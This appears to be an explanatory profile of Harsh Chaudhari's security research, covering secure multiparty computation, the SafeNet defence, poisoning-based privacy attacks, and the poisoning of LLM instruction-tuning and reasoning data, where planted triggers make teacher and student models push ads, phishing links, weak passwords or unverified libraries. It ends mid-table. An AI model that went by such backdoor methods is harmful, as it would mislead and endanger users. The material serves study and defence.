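# Harsh Chaudhari's research on poisoning and trigger attacks against language model systems

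## From secure computation to data poisoning

Harsh Chaudhari is a computer security researcher who studies attacks on machine learning systems. His main subject is data poisoning, in which an attacker makes a system behave as they want by adding or altering data it learns from or consults. He came to it from cryptography. Between 2017 and 2020 he took a research master's at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where Arpita Patra supervised his thesis, *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning via Multi-party Computation* (2020). In 2020 he spent a few months at Walmart Labs and a summer with the cryptography group at IBM Research in Bangalore. The following year he began a doctorate at Northeastern University in Boston under Alina Oprea, who works on the security of machine learning.

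According to his *cv*, Chaudhari was a student researcher at Google DeepMind in London from July 2024 to April 2025, working on how bias injected into large language models spreads. He and five co-authors published a paper on that subject in 2025. His current position is less certain, because he dates his doctorate 2021–26 and lists no position after it, while Oprea still includes him among her current doctoral students on her page *Alina Oprea*, which lists papers from 2026.

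Almost everything Chaudhari has published has several authors. His publication list, *Research*, marks the author order of the three cryptographic papers discussed below as alphabetical, so his first place on two of them does not show that he led the work. He lists eight talks between 2019 and 2024 by title only, so the evidence for his positions comes from jointly written papers. The closest he comes to a personal statement is on an older home page, *Harsh Chaudhari*, where he says the purpose of designing attacks is "to understand and mitigate threats to participating users".

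### Poisoning, triggers and access

An email service might train its spam filter on the messages that users mark as junk or as wanted. A spammer who opens a few hundred accounts and marks his own advertisements as wanted poisons the filter. The poisoning rate is the share of the training messages that he controls.

If the filter then let all spam through, the service would soon notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the planted behaviour appears only when a trigger is present. For example, the filter might sort mail correctly but pass every message that contains a certain invented brand name, which is the trigger. In work on language models the trigger is a word, phrase or topic in the user's query, and in the image experiments below it is a small pattern of pixels.

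Attackers also differ in what they can see. An engineer at the email service could have white-box access, meaning the engineer knows the filter's internal parameters. The spammer has black-box access, meaning he can only send test messages to his own accounts and see which folder they land in.

An attacker can also poison a system without changing its training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents fetched from a collection. For example, a travel assistant might look up hotel reviews before recommending a room. Anyone who can post a review can then supply text to the model, and Chaudhari's later paper *Phantom* describes an attack that exploits this access.

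### Computing on data that nobody may see

Chaudhari's master's research was in secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. For example, two hospitals could use them to count their combined cases of a rare disease, or to train a diagnostic model together, when the law forbids them to pool records.

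The basic trick is to split each number into random shares. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 16, as a clock wraps around at 12. The first hospital has 7 cases. It sends a random number, 12, to server A and 11 to server B, because 12 + 11 = 23, which wraps around to 7. The second hospital has 5 cases. It sends a random number, 9, to server A and 12 to server B, because 9 + 12 = 21, which wraps around to 5. Server A adds its shares, 12 and 9, and gets 5. Server B adds 11 and 12 and gets 7. The two results add up to 12, the correct total, and each server has handled only random-looking numbers.

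Real systems typically do the same with 64-bit numbers. The servers can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, but they must communicate to multiply them, because the product contains terms that mix one server's share with another's. Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications, so designers compete to have the servers exchange as few numbers as possible for each one.

The protocols also differ in what they guarantee when a server cheats. A semi-honest server follows the rules but tries to learn from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may do anything. The weakest common guarantee against a malicious server is abort, which lets the cheater halt the computation but not falsify the result. Fairness adds that the cheater gets the output only if the honest parties do. With guaranteed output delivery, everyone gets the output whatever the cheater does.

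*ASTRA* (Chaudhari, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses three servers and does part of the work in an offline phase, before any data arrive, when one server prepares random masks for the other two. Each multiplication then requires the servers to exchange two numbers in the semi-honest version and four in the malicious version, compared with nine in the best earlier protocol of the latter type.

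Adding a fourth server reduces much of this overhead. Chaudhari, Rachuri and Suresh (2019), in *Trident*, used it to cut communication during the online phase to three numbers per multiplication, with protection against a malicious server. The fourth server can stay switched off for most of that phase, which lowers the cost of renting servers. Byali, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *FLASH*, used the extra server to ensure that one corrupt server cannot stop the computation. They pointed out that if a company sells predictions using an abort-only protocol, one corrupt server could abort every query until the customers left. In FLASH, most messages come from two servers. If their versions disagree, a fourth party helps the recipient. Either the recipient obtains the right value, or both the recipient and the helper detect that one of the two senders is corrupt. The master's thesis grew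 out of this paper.

The table compares the three frameworks. Speeds are given as throughput relative to that of ABY3, a leading three-server framework of the time, measured on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

| Framework | Servers | Cheating servers tolerated | Guarantee against a malicious server | Reported speed against ABY3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 3 | 1 | Abort, or fairness at slight extra cost | Prediction: 1.02 to 2.93 times |
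| Trident | 4 | 1 | Fairness | Training: 27 to 81 times on a local network, 2 to 3 times over a wide-area network |
| FLASH | 4 | 1 | Guaranteed output delivery | Prediction: 277 to 1,390 times on a local network, 24 to 125 times over a wide-area network |

The large ratios need careful interpretation, partly because Trident and FLASH assume one more honest server than ABY3 does, and some of the gain comes from that extra trust. The gains also depend heavily on the network and the chosen configuration. The abstract of *Trident* gives a maximum training gain of 187 times, while the introduction gives almost 252. Later protocols soon improved on these results. *SWIFT* (Koti, Pancholi and colleagues, 2020) doubled the performance of FLASH at the same level of security, and *Tetrad* (Koti, Patra and colleagues, 2021) reduced the total number of values exchanged in a fair four-party multiplication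 to five, from six in Trident.

### The contribution nobody can inspect

All these guarantees concern the servers. A data owner, such as a hospital, can submit poisoned records without breaking the protocol, and the servers will train the model on them. The records arrive as random shares, which protects honest owners' privacy but also makes it hard for the servers to check for anything odd.

Chaudhari studied dishonest data contributors before he began his doctorate. The earliest poisoning paper in his list, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (Wadhwa, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), dates from his time at Walmart Labs, and he is the third of its five authors. The recommender systems they studied infer a shopper's tastes from other shoppers' ratings, so an attacker can register fake users whose ratings push a product up or down. The team injected fake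 profiles to test whether differential privacy would weaken the attack. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that no single person's record can change the result by much. This should also limit the influence of a single fake user, but an attacker who registers many is harder to defend against.

Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, brought the two lines of work together. They defined an adversary who controls some of the servers and also poisons the data of some owners, then showed that existing secure training frameworks fail against it. Their remedy is to stop training one model on everybody's data:

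1. Each owner sets aside part of its data for checking (a random tenth in the experiments) and trains its own model on the rest, on its own machines.
2. The owner splits the finished model and the set-aside data into shares and sends them to the servers.
3. Inside the secure computation, the servers measure every model's accuracy on the combined set-aside data and exclude models that fall below a threshold.
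4. When a query comes in, each remaining model votes for an answer, and the most common answer wins.

One poisoned owner can corrupt the single shared model in ordinary secure training, but only one vote in SafeNet. The vote is what stops a backdoor. The filter plays a smaller part, because a competent attacker trains on clean data as well as poisoned data and so produces a model that passes the accuracy test.

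A small count shows how far the protection reaches. Suppose that 20 models look at a handwritten digit, and 14 vote for 1 while 6 vote for 7. The attacker's best move is to turn a vote for 1 into a vote for 7, which narrows the gap by two. Three such switches leave the count at 11 to 9, and the answer stands. A fourth makes it 10 to 10. The prediction is therefore safe against three poisoned owners. In general, if the winner has c₁ votes and the runner-up c₂, the answer survives any attack on up to

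t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1

owners, where the brackets mean rounding up. A unanimous vote of 20 to 0 gives t = 9, the most that 20 owners can ever provide.

This holds for every kind of attack, known or unknown, because even an arbitrarily corrupted model casts only one vote. The guarantee is that the prediction stays the same, so if the honest models misread the digit to begin with, the ensemble still misreads it. A separate theorem covers accuracy. If each clean model errs with probability at most p, and the errors are independent, then an ensemble of m models classifies new samples correctly with high probability as long as fewer than m(1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)) owners are poisoned. With 20 owners and a 20 per cent error rate, the bound is 7.5, so up to seven owners can be poisoned. Independence is a generous assumption, since models trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same hard cases.

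Poisoned owners also supply some of the data used for checking, so they could try to make the filter reject honest models. Chaudhari and colleagues calculated how much checking data prevents this. With 20 owners, eight of them poisoned, and clean models that err at most 20 per cent of the time, 60 samples are enough for every clean model to pass with 99 per cent probability.

In the simplest experiment, 20 owners trained a model to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. Under standard secure training, a single poisoned owner planted a backdoor that worked on all 100 test images carrying the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 99 per cent, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack. With SafeNet, the backdoor never worked for any number of poisoned owners up to nine.

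Targeted attacks, which aim to change the answer on test samples chosen in advance, did somewhat better. When the attacker picked images on which a model had low confidence, one poisoned owner succeeded on 94 per cent of them under standard training and 21 per cent under SafeNet. Some of those successes would have been errors without any attack. Honest models also disagree on these low-confidence images, so the margin of votes is small.

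SafeNet made training faster as well as safer. The four-server framework used for comparison needed about 13,900 seconds to train a neural network with three hidden layers on pictures of clothing, making ten passes over the data. SafeNet needed 356 seconds, making it 39 times faster, and used 36 times less communication. The speedup counts only time inside the secure computation, and SafeNet achieves it by moving the training out of that computation and onto the data owners' machines.

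Prediction is slower than with a single model because every model has to run. One secure prediction took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.5 for the single model. If all owners start from the same public model and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the common part once, which reduces the slowdown from about eight times to 1.6 times. This shortcut assumes nobody has tampered with the public model.

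SafeNet's accuracy is also limited. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs split among ten owners, the ensemble reached 62.8 per cent, close to the 65 per cent of a model trained on the combined data. Its guaranteed accuracy fell to 51.9 per cent with one poisoned owner and 39.8 per cent with two. Very uneven data also reduced accuracy, since an owner with pictures of only one class cannot train a useful voting model. Chaudhari and colleagues answer that training is efficient enough for the owners to try SafeNet first, check the ensemble's accuracy and switch to another method if it is poor.

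Secure computation leaves a second gap, because a finished model can reveal facts about its training data even when nobody saw the data during training. To limit this, SafeNet's servers can add random noise to the vote counts. Replacing one owner's model changes at most two counts, by one vote each, so modest noise can hide any single owner's contribution, but it also makes the guarantee against poisoning probabilistic. SNAP, which Chaudhari and five co-authors released later in 2022, describes how an attacker can use poisoning to make such leaks worse.

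SafeNet limits the damage from poisoning but doesn't identify who caused it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) traces errors to the responsible data owners when a model is trained jointly under secure computation. It starts from a single wrong answer reported after deployment. Every training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, its gradient, and an example that helped cause the error should push in nearly the same direction as the wrong answer. UTrace measures this similarity at several saved stages of training, averages the highest scores within each owner's data and ranks the owners. Averaging only the highest scores helps when an owner has hidden a few poisoned records among thousands of clean ones. An earlier method, Camel, approximately removes one owner's data from the model and checks whether the error disappears. This works poorly when two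 owners hold the same poison, because the error remains after one copy is removed. Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten attacks on four datasets of images, text and malware, mostly with ten owners, of whom one to four were malicious. They found it effective even at low poisoning rates, assuming that fewer than half the owners are malicious and that whoever reports the error is honest.

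## Poisoning a training set to expose private information

UTrace starts from a reported wrong answer. Some attackers poison a training set to learn private information rather than to cause errors, and their victims may never notice anything to report. These attackers add records that make the trained model respond differently depending on other people's data, then query the model and use its responses to infer what that data contained.

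Property inference means learning a fact about a training set as a whole, such as the share of people in some group. A company could use it on a competitor's model to learn who the competitor's customers are. Membership inference means learning whether a particular record was in the training set. If a mental health clinic trained the model on its patients' records, finding that someone's record was in the set reveals that they were a patient. Both kinds of attack often use shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn how the target model is likely to behave. Chaudhari is first author on papers that present poisoning attacks of both kinds.

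### Measuring a group by poisoning it

*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) presents the property inference attack. Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 workers' records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. An attacker wants to know whether saleswomen make up 1 per cent of the records (100 people) or 3.5 per cent (350). Most saleswomen in the data earn less than $50,000. The attacker adds 40 records of saleswomen, falsely labelled as earning more.

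Those 40 records are only 0.4 per cent of the training set, but they make up much more of the group. If the company has 100 saleswomen, 40 of the 140 records in the group are now false, or 29 per cent. If it has 350, the false share is 40 in 390, or 10 per cent. The smaller the real group, the more the poison changes the model's view of it. The attacker measures that change as follows:

1. The attacker builds training sets that match each hypothesis, adds the 40 false records and trains up to four shadow models per hypothesis.
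2. The attacker queries these models about many saleswomen and converts each confidence score into a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the woman is a high earner. The logits roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits one curve for each hypothesis.
3. The attacker picks the threshold between the curves that minimises the sum of the two error probabilities. If the curves are equally wide, it lies halfway between their peaks.
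4. Once the company has trained its own model, the attacker queries that model about saleswomen too. If most of the logits are above the threshold, the attacker concludes that the group is the smaller one.

A theorem predicts how far the logits move. It assumes that the model's confidence matches the true probability of each label in its training data. If φ is the logit before poisoning, the logit afterwards is

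φ′ = log[r + e^φ(1 + r)], with r = p / (π(1 − p)t),

where p is the poisoning rate, t is the group's share of the clean data and π is the share of the group with the majority label, here low income. In effect, r counts the poisoned records for every clean record they compete with. Taking π as 1 for simplicity, r is 0.4 for the group of 100 and 0.11 for the group of 350. If a clean model gave a saleswoman a 5 per cent chance of a high income, the poison would raise it to 32 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. Adding more poison also narrows the curves, because r is the same for everyone in the group and increasingly outweighs the differences between individuals.

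The attack needs few shadow models because the curves are narrow and because each model provides logits for every group member the attacker queries. Earlier membership attacks took only one logit from each model and needed hundreds of models to estimate the same curve.

Chaudhari and colleagues ran the saleswomen test on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. SNAP distinguished 1 per cent from 3.5 per cent with 96 per cent accuracy at a poisoning rate of 0.4 per cent. Without poison, accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper's introduction attributes the 96 per cent result to a larger dataset, Census, but its experiments section reports it for Adult.

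Larger groups need more poison because more clean records counteract the false ones. For groups above a tenth of the data, the attack needed a poisoning rate of 5 per cent to exceed 90 per cent accuracy. The team found that poisoning only part of the group reduces the amount needed. In a test of whether white men made up 15 or 30 per cent of the Adult dataset, poisoning only those who had never married cut the required rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. This works if the never-married share of white men is about the same in both cases.

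Eight poisoned records were enough to tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a small group appeared in the data at all. The attacker can also estimate a group's size without starting from two candidate sizes, by training shadow models for different sizes and halving the search range each time. People with bachelor's degrees made up 10.0 per cent of the Census dataset. The attack estimated their share at 58.3 per cent without poisoning and 9.9 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent.

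An earlier attack by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues also used poison, but it trained 500 shadow models per hypothesis and then another model to classify their outputs. In a test of whether women made up 30 or 50 per cent of the Census dataset, SNAP reached 91 per cent accuracy at 3 per cent poisoning, against 57 per cent for the earlier attack. It took 13.6 seconds instead of 768.2, a 56.5-fold speed-up. The accuracy comparison somewhat favours SNAP because it used confidence scores, while the earlier attack used only labels. When both used only labels, SNAP was still more accurate, by 98 per cent to 70 on the share of women but by only 100 to 97 on the share of Black people.

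SNAP's attacker must know in advance the training algorithm, the model's architecture, the features it uses and the number of training records. The attacker also needs similar data, and in the experiments received half of each dataset while the model's owner trained on the other half. The attacker does not need the model's parameters or the owner's records, but must choose the target group before training begins. Results were weaker on some tasks. In a set of celebrity photographs, SNAP inferred the share of people wearing earrings with only 79 per cent accuracy at 10 per cent poisoning.

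Differential privacy offers little protection against SNAP because it is designed to let analysts publish facts about a population without exposing individuals, and SNAP infers a fact about the population. The parameter ε limits how much any one record can affect the result, and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 1, SNAP still succeeded 98 per cent of the time in inferring the share of Black people in Census. Its success on white men in Adult fell to 75 per cent, but by then the model was nearly useless for that group, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.07.

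### Finding one person when the model gives only labels

A bank that uses a model to decide on loans may tell applicants only yes or no. This makes membership inference much harder, because the usual attacks rely on a model being more confident about records it was trained on. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to make poisoning work under this restriction.

Chaudhari and colleagues judged attacks by their true-positive rate, the share of training-set members correctly identified, at a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged. They used this measure because an attack that exposes a few people with near certainty is a serious breach even if its average accuracy is poor. Truth Serum, an earlier attack that relies on the model's confidence scores, added eight mislabelled copies of each target record to the training set. This raised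 the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 16.2 to 91.4 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. When Chaudhari and colleagues combined the same kind of poisoning with the best label-only attack, that attack's true-positive rate fell to zero.

The attacker has to add the right number of mislabeled copies of the record, so that the model labels the record correctly if it trained on the real one and wrongly if it did not. Both versions of the model usually get the label right if there are no mislabeled copies, and both get it wrong if there are too many. In either case, the attacker cannot tell whether the record was in the training set.

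A simplified theory in the paper shows how narrow the useful range of poisoning can be. With two classes, the chance that the model labels the record correctly is 1/(1 + e^((k − m)/τ)), where k is the number of false copies, m is 1 if the record was in the training set and 0 if not, and τ describes how random the training is. With τ = ¼ and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best possible attack identifies 2 per cent of members without poison, 28 per cent with one false copy and 3 per cent with two. The formula treats all records alike, but in the experiments the same number of copies affected different images very differently.

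Chameleon therefore chooses the number of poisoned copies separately for each record. The attacker trains shadow models without the target record and checks their average confidence in its true label. If the confidence is still high, the attacker adds a copy of the record with a false label and trains again, stopping when the models misclassify the record. Models that did train on the record need more poisoned copies before they misclassify it, so they tend to still classify it correctly at that point. The attacker can do this for hundreds of records at once with the same shadow models.

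A single label carries little information, so the attacker also queries the target model with 64 slightly altered versions of the record, such as flipped or cropped copies of an image. The shadow models' confidence in these versions must closely follow their confidence in the original. The fewer versions the target model mislabels, the more likely the record was in the training set. The older label-only attack needed about 2,500 queries per record.

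The table gives true-positive rates for Chameleon, with those of the older attack in brackets.

| Dataset | At 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (road signs) | 3.1% (0.04%) | 11.4% (1.1%) | 35.0% (10.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 8.3% (0.08%) | 22.8% (1.3%) | 42.8% (11.6%) |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 29.6% (0.02%) | 52.5% (3.6%) | 79.4% (44.9%) |

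On the first two datasets, the older attack did little better than chance, flagging members about as often as non-members. Much of the gain comes from choosing the amount of poisoned data separately for each record. On CIFAR-10, the best fixed amount gave a true positive rate of only 8.1 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

Chameleon needed an average of 1.4 false copies per target on CIFAR-10 and reduced the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. That average is small, but across 500 targets it adds up to about 700 false images. With 25,000 clean training images, this is a poisoning rate of nearly 3 per cent.

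Differential privacy does stop this attack, because membership is a fact about one record. At ε = 100, a very loose setting, Chameleon's true-positive rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.6 to 6.1 per cent. At ε = 50 it was zero. However, the model's accuracy also dropped sharply, from 84.3 per cent without differential privacy to 56.8 per cent at ε = 50 and 49.4 per cent at ε = 4. Most of the loss came with the loosest setting, so relaxing ε within this range recovers little accuracy.

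### What changed with language models

The experiments in *SNAP* and *Chameleon* used classifiers, which sort a record or an image into one of a fixed set of classes. A language model produces text, which gives an attacker more direct ways to learn about its training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tried property inference on models trained on conversations between patients and doctors. One of their attacks has the model write many such conversations and counts how many involve, for example, a female patient. This attack needs no poisoning and worked well on models trained to reproduce both sides of the conversation.

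Two papers that Chaudhari co-authored also use no poisoning. One of them, *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025, with Chaudhari as fourth of six authors), adapts membership inference to the document collections used in RAG. Differentially private training cannot protect these documents, because the model never trains on them. The paper assumes an attacker who has a copy of a document and wants to know whether it is in the collection, but who, unlike the attacker in *Phantom*, cannot add documents.

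The attacker has a language model write 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without the document, each with a short description of the document's subject so that the target system will retrieve the document. A second model answers the questions using the document, and the attacker treats those answers as correct. The attacker then puts the questions to the target system, adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting a penalty for each "I don't know". An average score above a threshold suggests that the system has the document. The attacker sets the threshold by scoring documents known to be absent.

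Earlier attacks often involved asking the system directly whether it had a text, or telling it to repeat what it had retrieved. A detector built on GPT-4o flagged between 63 and 100 per cent of the queries from six such attacks, but only 1.2 per cent of the new attack's queries. Both this detector and a commercial one judged each query separately, so the tests do not show whether a system could detect 30 questions about one document from the same user.

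On a collection of medical texts, with Microsoft's Phi-4 as the answering model, the attack identified 89.7 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 26.5 per cent for the best earlier attack. On a collection about COVID-19 with Llama 3.1, however, it identified 29.2 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for an attack that asks the model to fill in missing words. Some false positives arose because the model could answer from general knowledge or from a similar document. Naseh and colleagues had removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from the collections, so a real archive with many overlapping texts would probably produce more false positives.

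The other paper, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024, with Chaudhari third of nine authors), measures how readily a model reproduces its training text. The standard test gives the model the opening of a training text, has it always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. The researchers pointed out that real chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random and that users can try again, so they asked how many attempts an attacker would need. If one attempt reproduces the text with probability q, then n attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. A single pass through the model gives the probability of each successive token, and multiplying these gives q.

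In one example the standard test failed because a single correct token ranked second, but random sampling reproduced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2 per cent of the time. A user would therefore need about six attempts on average, or 14 for a 90 per cent chance of success. Across 10,000 Enron emails, the standard test counted 1.3 per cent as extractable from Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. With unlimited attempts the figure rose to 9.04 per cent. The standard test can also overstate the risk, because if the attacker must be almost certain of success, the new measure reaches 1.3 per cent only after more than 169 attempts.

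A model might produce a text by luck if given enough attempts, so Hayes and colleagues also tested emails the model had never seen. They counted an email as reproducible if the model had at least a 90 per cent chance of producing it within 500,000 attempts. By that measure, 0.3 per cent of the unseen emails were reproducible, compared with 4.4 per cent of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam dataset, which is an imperfect match for office correspondence.

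Some of the same researchers later made this kind of comparison stricter. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argued that a claim of memorisation needs a baseline of unseen text from a similar source. For 10-token continuations from Wikipedia, they found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen text about 24 per cent as often as training text. Hayes and colleagues used 50-token continuations, which are much harder to guess. Cooper and colleagues also found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating a passage from a book can be evidence of memorisation, although nobody could extract the passage by repeated sampling. They therefore reserve the term "extractable" for text that an attacker could almost certainly obtain with a realistic number of attempts.

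In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker tampers with a language model so that it leaks secrets from its training data. The experiments used invented social security and credit card numbers. Leakage rose whether the victim trained the whole model or only a small add-on, while accuracy on standard reasoning tests changed by only one or two percentage points.

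## Poisoned training data that spreads between models and tasks

Poisoned training data can also change a language model's answers, for example by making it recommend a particular product. Chaudhari is first author of two papers on how far such a change can spread. In one, the change passes from a poisoned model to another model trained on its answers. In the other, training a model on altered solutions to chemistry problems changes its advice about online privacy.

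### How language models get their training data

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains it to do what users ask, using pairs of requests and good replies. Developers often buy these pairs from vendors, who hire contractors to write them. A dishonest contractor could submit poisoned pairs.

Large models are expensive to run, so many developers use distillation, which trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher model. In text-based distillation, the student learns from the teacher's written answers. In logit-based distillation, it learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, which carry more information. An attacker who poisons the teacher may therefore affect its students without tampering with their training.

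Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Developers teach this with examples that contain a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. Anyone can publish such examples on a site like Hugging Face, and a single trace can run to thousands of tokens, so checking them all takes a lot of work.

### From teacher to student

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied an attack they call Biased-Roots, in which an attacker pays a few contractors to add poisoned samples to a teacher model's instruction-tuning data. According to the contribution statement, Chaudhari proposed the problem with Jamie Hayes and Ilia Shumailov, and ran all the experiments.

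The attacker adds the samples once, has no other control over the training and does not know the design of either model. But they need examples of the kind of request the student's developer will later send to the teacher. In most of the experiments, the goal was to make the models advertise an invented company. The team had one language model add the advertising to otherwise useful answers and revise them until another model rated them nearly unbiased.

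In the targeted mode, all the poisoned samples come from one task, here summarising product reviews. The task acts as the trigger, and the models should behave normally on other tasks. In the untargeted mode, the samples come from many tasks, so that the advertising spreads as widely as possible.

The main teacher was Gemma2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, which the team trained on 10,000 samples from 20 tasks. The student, Gemma2-2B, then learned from the teacher's answers to 5,000 requests from ten other tasks. With 25 poisoned samples (0.25 per cent), the teacher advertised the company in 69.4 per cent of its review summaries and the student in 76.9 per cent. Neither model advertised on other tasks, even related ones such as summarising film reviews. Their scores on five subjects from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, stayed close to those of clean models.

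In the untargeted mode, the team used 50 poisoned samples. On the ten tasks used for distillation, 69.2 per cent of the teacher's answers and 73.6 per cent of the student's contained advertising. The gap was much larger on 50 tasks that neither model had trained on, where the rate was 5.6 per cent for the teacher and 33.4 per cent for the student.

### Testing the claim of amplification

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. The main targeted result is weak evidence for this. Across three training runs, the teacher's rate varied by ±9.8 percentage points and the student's by ±7.2, so the ranges overlap. The other experiments strengthen the case. The table shows the share of biased responses from teacher and student.

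| Teacher and student | Planted content | Target task | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B to Gemma2-2B | Advertising | 69.4% to 76.9% | 5.6% to 33.4% |
| Qwen2-14B to Qwen2-7B | Advertising | 93.2% to 95.6% | 1.6% to 38.0% |
| Qwen2-14B to Gemma2-2B | Advertising | 93.2% to 97.2% | 1.6% to 46.8% |
| Gemma2-9B to Qwen2-7B | Advertising | 55.6% to 74.6% | 4.4% to 44.8% |
| Gemma2-9B to Qwen2-7B | Phishing link | 82.8% to 92.2% | 5.6% to 32.0% |

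Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team also tested four non-advertising biases: setting children's poems in the United States, suggesting meat dishes, generating predictable passwords and importing an unverified software library. The student's rate was 13 to 26 points higher than the teacher's each time. This brings the total to nine comparisons on a target task, all in the same direction. Most have no measure of spread, and some share a teacher, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

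The paper's most striking figure, a 29-fold increase on unseen tasks, comes from the third row of the table. The increase is this large because only eight of the teacher's 500 responses (1.6 per cent) were biased. Eight more biased responses from the teacher would have halved the ratio. The increase in percentage points is a steadier measure and ranges from 26 to 45 across the five rows.

The increase probably comes from the student's training data. In the untargeted mode, the teacher learned from 50 biased answers among 10,000, while the student learned from 5,000 of the teacher's own answers, some 3,500 of which contained advertising. Distillation thus raised the share of biased examples from 0.5 per cent to about 69 per cent. A model trained mostly on answers containing advertising, across ten different tasks, will probably advertise elsewhere too, so the student's smaller size may have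 little to do with the increase. Training a second copy of the teacher on the same answers would help to test this.

Compared with text-based distillation, logit-based distillation raised the student's rate on the target task by 4.2 points but lowered it on unseen tasks from 36.6 to 32.8 per cent.

The result does not extend to every kind of planted behaviour. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used ordinary requests to distil students from six teachers with existing backdoors. Fewer than 6 per cent of the students' responses to triggered requests showed the planted behaviour. The triggers were rare words or phrases that seldom appeared in the ordinary requests, so the teachers almost never displayed the behaviour during distillation. When the researchers built triggers from words that are common individually but rare in combination, the success rate rose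 to about 60 per cent in students trained by logit-based distillation.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used similar triggers and compared the two kinds of distillation. Their teacher models refused nearly every request that contained the trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused at most 3 per cent of these requests, while students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19 and 85.5 per cent.

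The biases Chaudhari studies pass from teacher to student through text because they appear openly in the teacher's answers, so the student's developer could also notice them. In the untargeted mode, anyone who read a few dozen of those answers would find the same unknown company in most of them. In the targeted mode, the company would appear in about 7 per cent of the student's training data, all on one task.

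### Filtering out the poisoned samples

A vendor or developer could also try to remove the poison before the teacher learns from it. Chaudhari and colleagues tested three kinds of filter, and all failed. The first used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Clumsy poison tends to have high perplexity, but the poisoned answers averaged 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary ones. The test favoured the attacker, because Gemma2-27B both wrote the poisoned answers and measured their perplexity, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own writing.

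Existing bias detectors did no better, but they check for toxic, demeaning or hurtful language, which a polite advertisement doesn't contain. One classed 61.4 per cent of the clean answers as negative but only 32.9 per cent of the poisoned ones, perhaps because an accurate summary of a bad review sounds negative.

The team also had a larger language model, Qwen2-32B, rate each sample for bias of any kind on a scale from 1 to 10. Its scores for poisoned samples looked the same as its scores for clean ones. The attackers had refined their poison against Qwen2-14B, a smaller model from the same family, so a model from another family might detect more.

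All these filters search for bias in general because the defender does not know what the attacker has planted. Chaudhari and colleagues propose giving the rater rules for each task. For example, a summary of a product review should not suggest other products, and generated code should import only approved libraries. People would then check whatever the rater flagged. The researchers did not test this remedy, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker may get around it. Someone would also have to write rules for every task, and the public collection used in these experiments has 1,616 tasks.

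Such rules work only if the poison contains something they can forbid. In *Phantom Transfer*, a different attack from Chaudhari's *Phantom*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write short answers to everyday requests while favouring a target such as the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable sympathy for it. Models trained on the rest still came to favour the target. The attack still worked when a rater with a full description of it screened the answers, and also when another model rewrote every answer. However, these training sets consisted entirely of poisoned samples, far more than a few contractors could supply.

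### From one subject to another

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) examines the poisoning of public reasoning datasets. One popular dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, had about 76,000 downloads a month. In the attack, someone publishes a dataset in which about 1 per cent of the reasoning traces contain extra material, but the questions and correct final answers are unchanged. Checking the answers does not reveal this kind of attack, which is called clean-label poisoning. Chaudhari proposed the problem and ran the attack experiments with Ethan Rathbun.

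Most experiments used Qwen2.5-14B and s1K, a set of 1,000 reasoning examples. The team poisoned ten of these, all organic chemistry problems. For the coding experiment, they poisoned 200 of 20,000 programming examples from Open Thoughts. They then asked 100 new questions on the target topic and counted the answers that showed the planted behaviour.

| Poisoned examples | Planted behaviour | Success |
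|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | Recommending an invented chemistry textbook | 79% |
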